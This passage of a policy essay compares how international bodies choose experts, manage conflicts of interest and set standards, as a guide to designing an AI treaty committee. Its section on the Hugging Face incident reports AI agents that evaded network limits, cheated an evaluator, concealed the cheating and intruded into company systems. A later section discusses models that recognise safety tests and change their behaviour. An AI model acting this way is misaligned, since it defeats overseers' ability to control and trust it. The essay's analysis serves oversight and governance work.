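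The result was a compromise in which the UN held an open call for candidates and gave "due consideration" to governments' nominations. Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that there were more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them. Guterres then recommended a single list of 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint.

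The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The result was 117 in favor and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence." The Inquirer reported that the US also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, and that it refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

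Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list, Ukraine couldn't reject one candidate. A single vote does protect scientists, since governments can't remove them one by one for unwelcome opinions. A treaty could keep the single vote but first give states a month to raise conflicts of interest with an independent ethics office. The UN Assembly voted eight days after the list was announced, going by the dates in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

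The European Commission used a simpler procedure for the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act. It ran an open call and chose the 60 experts itself. That suits a union with one regulator, but the parties to a global treaty have no one they all trust to choose the experts. Under the MIRI drafts, the obvious choice would be the director-general, but a committee ought to be checking the director-general's scientific judgments. National academies of science could draw up the shortlist instead, although some academies depend heavily on their governments.

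### Regional balance and expertise

The resolution calls for geographical and gender balance and allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The 40 members have 37 nationalities among them, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

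Nationality is a poor guide to where people work. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists at least seven members who work at American universities or companies, including citizens of Iran, Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. A rule based on residence would spread the seats more evenly but would exclude many leading scientists from poorer countries, who often moved abroad to do their research.

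Reserving seats by region also makes it harder to appoint members with the necessary technical skill. The UN panel includes a philosopher, a physicist and a specialist in children's rights, which suits its broad mandate. A committee advising on a compute limit would need people who have managed large training runs, and few countries have any. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. It also found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

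The UN panel dealt with part of this problem by dividing its work among seven subject groups. Members ranked the groups by how much they could contribute to each, and they could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A treaty committee could similarly fill its main seats by region and its technical teams by skill alone. The main committee would still need several members who could spot a technical team's mistakes, because otherwise the members chosen by region would have no real influence.

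### Terms and pay

UN panel members serve for three years, and the EU's experts serve renewable two-year terms. Short terms keep a committee's knowledge current in a fast-moving field, but renewable terms give members a reason to please whoever reappoints them. A single longer term would therefore be safer for a committee with binding powers. Its members could leave in rotation, so that regular new appointments keep its knowledge current.

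The UN panel as a whole has a similar problem, because it will report to governments that may soon decide whether to continue it. The General Assembly may make that decision at a review during the session that opens in September 2027, about halfway through the first members' terms.

The resolution does not mention a salary. It calls for voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, for example to help people from developing countries travel to meetings. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), most members attended two or three meetings a week while writing the first report. If a committee doesn't pay for that much time, it favors people whose employers will, such as large companies and rich universities.

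A treaty body that had to judge training runs within days would need at least some full-time members. Twenty experts at $500,000 a year each would cost $10 million a year. That is a modest sum for governments, but leading AI companies could still offer more to the experts they most wanted.

### Interests in the companies being judged

Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. No member's biography lists OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer.

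Industry scientists also serve on the Montreal Protocol's technology panel, where their knowledge of substitutes has been useful. Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid in AI because few organizations train the leading models, and those organizations keep most details secret. Someone who knows how a frontier model was made probably learned it as an employee, may own shares that a ban would make worthless, and may have signed a contract that forbids sharing the information. Academics aren't fully independent either, because many rely on companies for grants, computing power or access to models. Oweke adds that industry funding skews the whole field toward commercial applications and away from research on AI's effects on society.

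Charitable money can create conflicts of interest too, since some donors to AI research have also invested in AI companies. Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. Such ties don't show that anyone changed a finding, but they make it easy for a government to dismiss findings it dislikes.

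Because the field is small, the same people also hold several posts. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Peter Kahl, 2026) gives Bengio as an example. Besides co-chairing the UN panel, Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and sits on the EU's panel. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a British research program that awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded. The British government says the board has no role in choosing grants, and Kahl alleges no misconduct. Kahl worries that each institution checks its own appointment but nobody checks how the roles interact. Governments face a further problem, because agreement among three international bodies that share a leading member is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

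The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests and to keep the information up to date. Kahl reports that the UN assessed these declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal from decisions. The public has seen much less. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, July 2026) pointed out that the report named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and included no declarations of members' interests. The paper called this a lack of transparency rather than evidence of industry control.

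At the General Assembly's June briefing, the EU's delegate had asked about conflicts of interest. On independence, Ressa mentioned that the panel's membership is balanced, that its members serve as individuals and draft collectively, and that it stays in contact with every region. These practices make it harder for one member to control a report, but readers can't tell from them who stepped aside from which discussion.

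### Remedies and their costs

The EU has the strictest rule. Its experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one when they apply or during their term. Each expert's declaration of interests is public, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a guide to the EU panel. Under the regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), experts must also declare relevant circumstances of close family members and update their declarations whenever circumstances change.

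This rule would exclude at least four of the UN panel's members, along with their current knowledge of how large companies work. It would still admit someone who left a company the month before. A treaty could require a two-year gap before and after service, but young researchers would have to give up a large part of their careers, and the committee might end up with members with outdated experience.

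Company scientists could instead testify without a vote. The committee would still get their knowledge, but its members would need enough expertise to notice a misleading answer. The Stockholm committee's mistake about UV-328 in aircraft shows how easily experts can accept an industry's account of its own products.

Recusal is a good remedy when the committee is judging a single model, but it works badly for general rules. A Google scientist could leave the room while the others discussed a Google model, and would also have to leave for a rival's model, since Google might gain from a pause. But a lower compute limit affects every leading developer at once, so every member with a company tie would have to step aside. If six of 15 members had such ties, the remaining nine would decide, and they might know the least about large training runs.

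The simplest remedy for conflicts of interest is to publish members' declarations of interests. Tucker and colleagues compare three existing practices: the European Medicines Agency puts individual forms in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee review them in confidence. They favor the most open of these for AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on Scientific Panel of Experts* proposed that the EU publish its experts' declarations within two weeks. Some good candidates would refuse to expose their finances, and publishing a conflict does not remove it.

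For that reason, Tucker and colleagues also want recusal rules, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled funding in place of earmarked national donations. They would separate the panel from its secretariat too, because the UN office that coordinates it has its own policy aims. Donors might give less to a pool that brought them no individual credit. Independence is worth that loss of funding for an advisory panel, and even more so for a treaty committee that can stop a company's work.

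The EU's ban on current employees is the best starting point for a committee with that power. If company scientists could vote, every government that lost would have grounds to reject the decision. They can share their knowledge with the committee by testifying instead.

### Access to company data and the Hugging Face brief

Even a committee with no company ties depends on companies for its evidence unless it can demand their records. The UN panel lacks that power because its mandate is to synthesize existing research. It had to write its first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, without being able to demand company records.

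The brief is about AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI was training and testing such agents on cybersecurity tasks between May and July 2026. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes how the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator, and tried to hide the cheating. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

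*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. In it, Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for this: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three were present. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but the panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

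The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It added that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable, and that stopping this incident gives no assurance that more capable agents could be stopped. In keeping with its mandate, it made no recommendations but reviewed safeguards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power as options.

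It is unclear whether any government acted on the brief, and none had a duty to respond. The panel released it as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, and Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days later. On 9 October, the EU's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The meeting may have been a response to the breach itself rather than to the UN's account of it.

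Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had studied the wrong problem. In their view, the agents had done what OpenAI built them to do. Harmful shortcuts were the logical result of the company giving the agents a fixed goal and weak rules, then removing the legitimate ways to reach the goal. They wanted more attention to the company's legal liability. They also objected to language that attributed motives to software, such as the passage that described agents as willingly risking their own reward as a "sacrifice" for the group.

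The objection to the language is reasonable, because an agent's written messages are weak evidence of anything like a motive. But the panel acknowledged the security failures, and a company can be liable for an accident that also reveals a flaw in how it trains models. The main cause matters for a treaty. Better isolation of test systems may be enough if poor security explains most of the incident, but a committee might have to restrict the training methods if they produced the behavior. Investigators could test this by retraining similar agents with different rewards or by running the same agents in a better-designed environment, but both would require access to OpenAI's systems. The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies and an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group.

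The EU's panel has a better way to get such evidence. If the panel gives good reasons, the Commission can require a developer to hand over information the panel needs, and can appoint panel members to help evaluate a model. The experts sign confidentiality declarations, but companies will still worry that an expert may later work for a rival. A treaty committee might therefore have to read the most sensitive material at the company's site and publish only its conclusions.

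### Whether governments may edit the findings

Governments have the most influence over the text at the IPCC. They agree on the outline of each report and nominate authors, and a bureau they elect selects from the nominees. The authors write several drafts, which outside experts and governments review. Government delegates then approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can resist changes that contradict the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole without rewriting.

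A government can't easily dispute a sentence it has approved, but any government can hold up a sentence it dislikes. In 2014, delegates removed about three-quarters of the draft summary's section on international cooperation, according to Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the full report's chapter on the subject. The chapter kept the material, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary.

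Line-by-line approval would be a serious mistake for a committee that helps enforce an AI ban. If the committee found that a company had trained a dangerous model, the company's government could block the sentence reporting it. The procedure is also slow. Oweke puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years, so a similar report on AI commissioned in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, might only be appearing now.

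The International AI Safety Report gives governments a much smaller role. Kahl writes that its chair had authority over its scope and chose its writers and senior advisers. Thirty countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU can each nominate a representative to a panel that advises the chair on content, according to the British government's membership notice for the report. These representatives can object to the content, but the writers make the final decision.

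This arrangement is fast enough to produce a report each year, but it depends heavily on one chair and one host government. In April 2025, Britain announced that it would award a £720,000 contract without competition to Mila, the Canadian institute that Bengio founded, to employ staff for the report. Britain prepared a conflict-of-interest assessment but has not published it. A treaty committee would need support from more than one government, because rival governments would not let one of them both choose the chair and provide the funding.

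The UN panel has full control over its text, and no UN body reviews or approves its findings. Governments can comment at briefings up to twice a year. The 40 members still soften their conclusions to some extent because they seek broad consensus. Ressa described the preliminary report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling," and told the General Assembly that consensus pushes a text toward the center.

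Tucker and colleagues would have the panel publish competing views and state its confidence in each finding. Governments would then quote whichever expert suited them, but they could also see which warnings had wide support and which came from a minority. To speed up publication, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that working groups publish preliminary drafts as soon as they had approved them. The panel similarly released its Hugging Face brief as an "advance unedited version."

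Besides reporting, the EU's panel can send the European Commission a "qualified alert." It can do this if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk in the EU, or that a model meets the legal conditions for "systemic risk" but hasn't been classified that way. The alert must state the facts and reasons behind it. The Commission doesn't have to act on the alert, but it can respond by demanding documents, evaluating the model and, if necessary, ordering the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

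The panel has existed only since June 2026, and it is unclear whether it has sent any alerts. Its special meeting in October covered loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The alert procedure is promising in design, but its performance can't be judged until an alert and the response to it are known.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | Governments' role in the text | What can follow from a finding |
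|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Bureau elected by governments | Approve the summary line by line | Governments decide whether to act |
| International AI Safety Report | Chair | Nominees advise | Governments decide whether to act |
| UN panel | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints | Comment at briefings | Discussion at an annual UN meeting |
| EU panel | European Commission | No approval needed for an alert | Commission may investigate and restrict a model |

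### Political legitimacy and scientific credibility

Oweke argues that a scientific panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that each can undermine the other. Governments trust a panel that represents different countries and responds to their priorities, while scientists look for rigorous methods and the freedom to publish uncomfortable evidence. Too much government involvement damages a panel's credibility, but governments may ignore one that has no connection with them.

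Oweke considers the UN panel's procedures its weak point. Member states set the IPCC's rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval, while the UN resolution left the UN panel to write its own. In February 2026, Britain's delegate asked the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result. This is good advice and would take little effort to follow. If a panel invents its procedures during a dispute, the losing side will suspect that the panel chose them to get a particular answer.

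The argument is less convincing about why governments act. Legitimacy and credibility make a finding harder to dismiss, but they don't change what a government stands to lose by accepting it. The IPCC has had both for decades, and global emissions kept rising. The Rotterdam Convention's experts were nominated by governments and followed a sound process, but a few exporting countries still blocked the listing of chrysotile.

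A committee's legitimacy also depends on which governments support it. Of the UN's 193 members, 117 (about 61%) voted for the UN panel, but the United States, which has three-quarters of the leading AI computing power, voted no even though the panel included two American scientists. Broad support may be enough for a report meant to inform the world, but a ban on superintelligence needs the consent of the states where developers could build it. Those states are likely to care more about protecting their secrets and preventing a rival from controlling the committee than about regional balance.

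Governments can have a large role without changing the findings. They can set the committee's questions, approve its procedures, appoint its members from a vetted list and decide how much risk to accept. The committee would publish its findings on a fixed date, and any government that disagreed could publish a reply alongside them. A government could still reject the science, but it would have to do so publicly.

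## Setting safety standards and getting states to follow them

A committee's findings protect people only once governments turn them into rules that companies have to follow. For AI systems that a treaty permits, those rules would be safety standards. At the bodies that write standards for aircraft, nuclear plants and food, experts draft the standards and states approve them, but states have very different reasons to comply with each body's standards.

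### Civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, says it has more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices. States are expected to follow the standards or report that they don't, but are only expected to try to follow the recommended practices.

One standard began with the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 in March 2014. Many cockpit voice recorders kept only the last two hours of sound. The plane flew on for hours after it turned off course, so even if searchers had found such a recorder, it wouldn't have had the sound from the turn.

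Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert studies of international bodies, describes how ICAO turns such a problem into a standard. The council refers it to the Air Navigation Commission, a group of 19 experts whom member states nominate and the council appoints. One of the commission's technical panels researches the subject and drafts a text, which the commission finalizes. Two-thirds of the council's 36 member states must vote for the standard. All 193 ICAO members then have three months to object, and a majority can stop it. The process usually takes about two years.

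ICAO's council voted in March 2016 to require 25-hour cockpit voice recorders in large new aircraft from 2021. European law required them too, but the United States kept its two-hour rule. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight, and the recorder recorded over the audio before investigators could save it. Congress ordered 25-hour recorders that May, eight years after ICAO adopted the standard.

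ICAO allows such delays. Under its founding treaty, *The Chicago Convention* (1944), a state that finds a standard impracticable, or considers a different rule necessary, doesn't need permission to depart from it and only has to notify ICAO of the difference. This makes standards easier to adopt, since a government that dislikes one has little reason to fight it. But other countries then depend on accurate notices, which they often don't get. *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a 2013 paper from ICAO's council, called the state of notification "far from satisfactory." Many governments had no procedure for spotting differences and couldn't keep up with the number of amendments. ICAO itself took 22 months on average to publish the notices it examined. AI standards would probably change more often than aviation standards, so the backlog could be worse.

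Governments comply with ICAO's minimum standards mainly because their airlines want to fly abroad. The Chicago Convention requires each member state to recognize another's aircraft certificates and pilot licenses if they were issued under rules that meet those standards. An aircraft whose certificate records that it falls short of the standards can enter another country only with that country's permission.

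The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses this leverage systematically, auditing foreign regulators and rating each country as meeting ICAO standards or not. After it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could continue their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones, and American airlines couldn't sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names. The FAA also gave Mexico's regulator technical help, and restored the higher rating in September 2023.

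ICAO audits governments by asking them for evidence that their laws, inspectors and procedures meet its standards. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives an average score of 68.67% for audit work from 2022 to 2024. Governments scored lowest, at 57.14%, on resolving safety problems they already knew about. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audits and follow-up activities in 2025, which identified 2,862 shortcomings and closed 985. At 20 a year, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach every member state once.

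An audit score measures the oversight that a government can document, which is only loosely related to how safe its airlines are. New Zealand scored 70.05% in 2025, close to the world average, although the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026) reported that the auditors found no significant safety issues. Nigeria had almost the same score in 2023 and rose to 91.45% after a follow-up visit in April 2026, according to Izuora (2026) in *Nigeria Records Improved Aviation Safety Performance*.

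Flying is still very safe. Airlines had four fatal accidents in about 38 million flights in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. ICAO isn't solely responsible for this record, since manufacturers, insurers and national regulators also work to prevent crashes, which are expensive for everyone involved.

The system's main weakness is that it depends on the regulator in the country where a plane is built. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees, and other countries accepted its judgment. Two crashes then killed 346 people. ICAO had no power to ground the plane, so governments did it one by one in March 2019, with the FAA among the last.

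### Nuclear safety

Besides inspecting nuclear material, the IAEA writes safety standards for reactors, radioactive waste and radiation. Specialist committees draft the standards, and member states can comment on the drafts. A Commission on Safety Standards, made up of senior national officials appointed by the director general, then endorses the text. The IAEA's 35-state board approves the principles and main requirements, and the director general can issue the more detailed guides.

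The finished standards bind the IAEA and the projects it assists. Governments can otherwise choose whether to adopt them. Some do because they want the agency's help with a first nuclear plant, and others because neighbors and investors expect it. A 1994 treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adds peer pressure but no penalties. Its members must report on their nuclear plants every three years and answer each other's questions.

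Peer pressure didn't prevent the Fukushima disaster. An IAEA team that visited in 2007 at Japan's invitation advised the government to clarify the roles of its two nuclear safety bodies. When the tsunami struck in 2011, Japan's main regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan created an independent regulator the next year. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 treaty to strengthen its requirements for reactors, including upgrades to old ones, but the United States and others resisted. In 2015, the members settled for a declaration that isn't legally binding.

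The IAEA's rules for transporting radioactive material have been more effective because ICAO and the International Maritime Organization copied them into their own rules for dangerous goods. An airline that carries medical isotopes therefore has to follow standards that the IAEA could only recommend. An AI standards body without legal powers could get similar results if national regulators, insurers or large buyers of AI required compliance with its standards.

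Voluntary standards are less risky for reactors than they would be for advanced AI. A meltdown does most of its damage in the country that allowed it, so that country's government has strong reasons of its own to be careful. If a company lost control of an AI system, much of the damage could be abroad, and the company's government would have less reason to pay for precautions.

### Food safety and the ractopamine vote

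The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies founded in 1963, sets international food standards. It separates science from politics more clearly than ICAO or the IAEA does. Independent toxicologists estimate how much of a substance people can safely eat, and governments then vote on the limit.

Ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, tested this arrangement. In a small human trial, a dose of 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight had no measurable effect on volunteers' hearts. The toxicologists divided this dose by a safety factor of 50 and rounded the result to a limit of 1 microgram per kilogram a day. By that limit, a person weighing 60 kilograms could eat 60 micrograms a day. The proposed limit for meat was 10 micrograms per kilogram, so a 300-gram steak would contain at most 3 micrograms.

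The European Food Safety Authority objected in 2009 that the trial, with only six volunteers, was too small to establish a safe dose. Both groups of scientists had the same data but disagreed about how much evidence was enough, a question that involves judgment about acceptable risk as well as science.

After years without consensus, Codex adopted the ractopamine limit in July 2012 by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. The United States and Brazil supported it, while the EU and China, which banned the drug, opposed it.

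Governments fought over this voluntary standard because of trade law. Under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety, a country whose rules conform to Codex standards is presumed to be acting legally, while one with stricter rules may have to justify them with a scientific risk assessment. The vote therefore gave meat exporters a stronger case against countries that banned ractopamine.

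Even so, the EU and China kept their bans. In a similar, earlier dispute over growth hormones in beef, the EU lost at the WTO in 1998 and then put up with American tariffs on its exports for years rather than lift its ban.

If an AI treaty copies this part of the food system, it should make its standards a minimum and state explicitly that countries may go further. WTO law can require a country to justify food standards stricter than Codex, but it doesn't require any country to be as strict as Codex. If AI standards had the same legal status, a government that banned a dangerous foreign model might have to defend the ban, while a government with no AI rules would face no challenge.

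| Body | Who drafts | Who adopts | May a state depart from the standard? | Main reason to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Technical panels and a commission of 19 experts | Council, by two-thirds | Yes, if it notifies ICAO | Access to foreign airports |
| IAEA safety standards | Specialist committees | Board or director general | Yes, except in IAEA-assisted projects | Assistance and peer pressure |
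| Codex | Government committees, using independent toxicologists' advice | Member states, by majority if consensus fails | Yes, but a stricter rule may need scientific justification | Protection under trade law |

### Certifying national regulators

An international AI organization could check companies directly or check whether each government is doing so competently. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the second approach, with aviation as one of its models. The proposed International AI Organization would certify a country if its laws met international standards and its regulator could enforce them.

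They suggest, for example, that a certified country might have to license AI models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train large models, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The MIRI drafts also set their upper limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, but would ban training above it rather than require a license.

Trade would give countries an incentive to meet the standards. Certified countries would refuse products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. For example, a carmaker that designed its brakes with an uncertified country's AI model might be unable to sell its cars anywhere in Europe. Certified countries could also refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified ones.

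Trager and colleagues also consider making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments usually hope that someone else will punish a violator. Under this rule, each country's law would already impose the restrictions, and a government that wanted to spare a violator would have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate. The arrangement is strong as long as the big markets stay in, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one left, others might follow.

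Certifying governments has practical advantages over inspecting companies. A company would show its training methods only to its own country's regulator, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to steal them. A small country that couldn't afford a regulator could ask the international organization to monitor its companies. The organization could judge a country's results as well as its laws, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. The task force has no legal authority, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls. According to Microsoft, its recommendations have spread to about 200 economies, partly because private banks help enforce them.

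The organization would still need to know how fast algorithms were improving. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP should come down as they get better, but companies keep their best algorithms secret. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators could partly solve this by estimating the improvement from how much compute a model used and how well it performs, without seeing the algorithm.

Aviation is a less helpful precedent in other respects. An official can stop a plane on the runway, but a customs officer can't tell which AI model wrote the software in an imported machine. People can also use a foreign model over the internet, or download its weights if the developer has released them. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would need to develop further to deal with software.

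A bigger problem is that market access gives small countries little power over large ones. The FAA could put pressure on Mexico because Mexican airlines need American passengers. When the United States kept two-hour voice recorders, no country turned American planes away. The United States would be even harder to discipline over AI because it has three-quarters of the leading AI computing power, and a country that refused American AI could hurt itself more. The certificate would work best on countries that buy chips and sell to larger markets, but other countries are more likely to build the most dangerous systems first.

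Certification would also rely heavily on the regulators of a few countries. If an American agency approved a dangerous model because it trusted the developer's tests, every certified country might admit the model, much as countries admitted the 737 MAX after American regulators approved it. A treaty could reduce this risk by letting any member state request a second assessment, although the developer would then have to reveal its secrets to more people.

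The proposal covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues argue that military agreements would take longer and shouldn't delay civilian rules. This limit is reasonable for safety standards, but certification alone couldn't enforce a ban on superintelligence, because a military laboratory could build it outside the system.

### Bank regulation as a model

Stauffacher prefers bank regulation as a model because it left most rules to national governments. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators agreed on common requirements only for the banks whose collapse could endanger the financial system. These banks must hold extra capital, accept closer supervision and plan for their own failure.

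The AI version would have three layers. A treaty would set binding rules for the few systems that pose extreme risks. Governments and companies would voluntarily share testing methods, model documentation and a common format for incident reports. Countries would keep setting their own rules on everything else, such as content and data. Stauffacher expects the voluntary layer to attract support because incompatible rules are expensive, and wants governments to begin it without waiting for the treaty.

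The narrow scope is an advantage because a government can more easily accept strict rules for a handful of models than for its whole technology sector. International standards can also have influence without a treaty, as they do in banking. The committee that writes the banking standards has no legal power, but large countries can refuse to admit foreign banks that are poorly supervised at home. Since 1991, American law has allowed the Federal Reserve to reject such a bank's application to open a branch.

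The record is mixed, however. In March 2023, the Swiss bank Credit Suisse collapsed even though it was on the list of systemically important banks and had more capital than the rules required. Customers had lost confidence and withdrawn their money. Swiss authorities arranged a sale to its rival UBS instead of using the plan they had prepared for Credit Suisse's failure. A few days earlier, Silicon Valley Bank had failed in California. It was too small for the international list, and Congress had loosened the American rules for banks of its size in 2018. The US government still guaranteed all its deposits because it feared that panic would spread.

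Credit Suisse passed its regulators' test before it collapsed, and Silicon Valley Bank never had to take the strictest one. AI regulation could fail in the same two ways. A model might meet every requirement and still behave dangerously, or the danger might come from a cheaper model below the testing threshold. Taxpayers and central banks could limit the damage from the bank failures, but there may be no equivalent for AI.

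### Who writes AI standards now

A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does the most established international work on AI standards. Its members are national standards bodies, each with one vote, and companies supply much of the expertise. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, found that by August 2024 such groups had worked mostly on terminology and general management of AI, and little on the most advanced models.

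Fort also called the process slow. ISO and IEC usually revise a standard every five years, although a committee can start sooner. On the usual schedule, a standard published just before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would be due for revision in late 2027. Most of the standards also cost money to read, which is a poor arrangement for rules that protect the public.

Companies don't have to follow ISO and IEC standards unless a law or contract refers to them. European lawmakers planned to have the AI Act rely on standards in this way, and asked European standards bodies to write the technical details, but those bodies missed their first deadline, in 2025. A treaty organization can save a lot of work by using other bodies' standards, but it may have to delay its rules until those standards are finished.

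The best-known current standard, ISO/IEC 42001, shows what industry can already agree on. It requires an organization to assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks and keep improving its procedures. A private auditor can certify that an organization does all this, but the certificate doesn't mean that its models are safe.

Government AI safety institutes have more relevant technical knowledge. Nine countries and the EU formed a network of institutes in November 2024, and its members have since run joint tests to compare their methods. In December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network can improve tests and help members agree on how to run them, but it can't approve a model or bind a government, and China is not a member.

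Fort compared three groups of countries that could write standards. Like-minded countries could move quickly and supply ample expertise, but others might not accept the result. A worldwide group would have more legitimacy but move more slowly. A group that included both the United States and China would fall in between, and Fort thought it could suit standards that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. For a treaty on dangerous AI, the group with both countries seems the best place to start, because a standard that either one rejects would leave out some of the leading developers.

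### Can a model pass or fail a safety test?

A certificate is useful only if the test it is based on can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Researchers don't yet have AI tests that do this reliably.

According to Fort, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology thought in 2024 that shared testing practices were ready to be standardized, but that methods of explaining how models work needed more basic research. Regulators may therefore agree on how to run a test before they know what a good result proves.

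Regulators could instead approve a model because it was too weak to cause a catastrophe. This standard would not last long, because developers are trying to make their next models stronger. Once models could cause a catastrophe, regulators would need evidence that a model was trustworthy or that people could control it.

Another difficulty is that a model may recognize a test and change its behavior. Car regulators have faced the same problem. In 2015, American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. The EU responded by adding tests on ordinary roads. AI regulators could similarly examine samples of a model's real work, while protecting users' privacy. This would help them find common faults, but it would be much less useful for catching a rare act that could cause a disaster the first time it happened.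 A model might also learn to recognize this kind of check.

Imperfect tests can still catch dangerous models. If a model helps untrained volunteers complete a task that resembles making a weapon, regulators have good evidence that it is dangerous, whether or not it detected the test. A good result is weaker evidence, so for now regulators can reasonably use tests to reject models, but they shouldn't treat a model that passes as safe.

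Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which still gives overseers a chance to notice a harmful plan. Regulators could also set a standard that protects this evidence by requiring developers to preserve the reasoning and report any training method that makes it less reliable. This might make some models slower or more expensive. A single company would hesitate to accept those drawbacks alone, so a common standard would help.

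### Standards for process, security and incident reporting

Regulators can check many useful precautions without measuring a model's goals. A security standard, for example, could require a developer to protect its model weights from theft, and the regulator could test this by hiring specialists to attempt a break-in. A process standard could require a named executive to approve each large training run, a separate team to review the decision, and the company to keep records of both.

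People overlooked basic cybersecurity practices in the Hugging Face incident, which shows why ordinary precautions matter. Investigators may never agree on what OpenAI's agents were "trying" to do, but an inspector could have checked beforehand whether the test environment was properly sealed off.

Incident reporting is a particularly good subject for an early international standard. California passed a law in 2025 that gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A treaty could set similar deadlines and a common format, so that regulators in one country could recognize a problem already seen in another. Rival governments might accept this more readily than foreign inspections, since a report can describe a failure without revealing how to train the model.

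Reports would also give scientists some of the data they now lack. Aviation experts can estimate which failures are dangerous because they have studied thousands of accidents and near misses. If AI developers reported every time a model escaped a test environment or deceived a monitor, scientists could learn which warning signs precede these incidents. That knowledge might eventually lead to standards based on measurements of a model's behavior.

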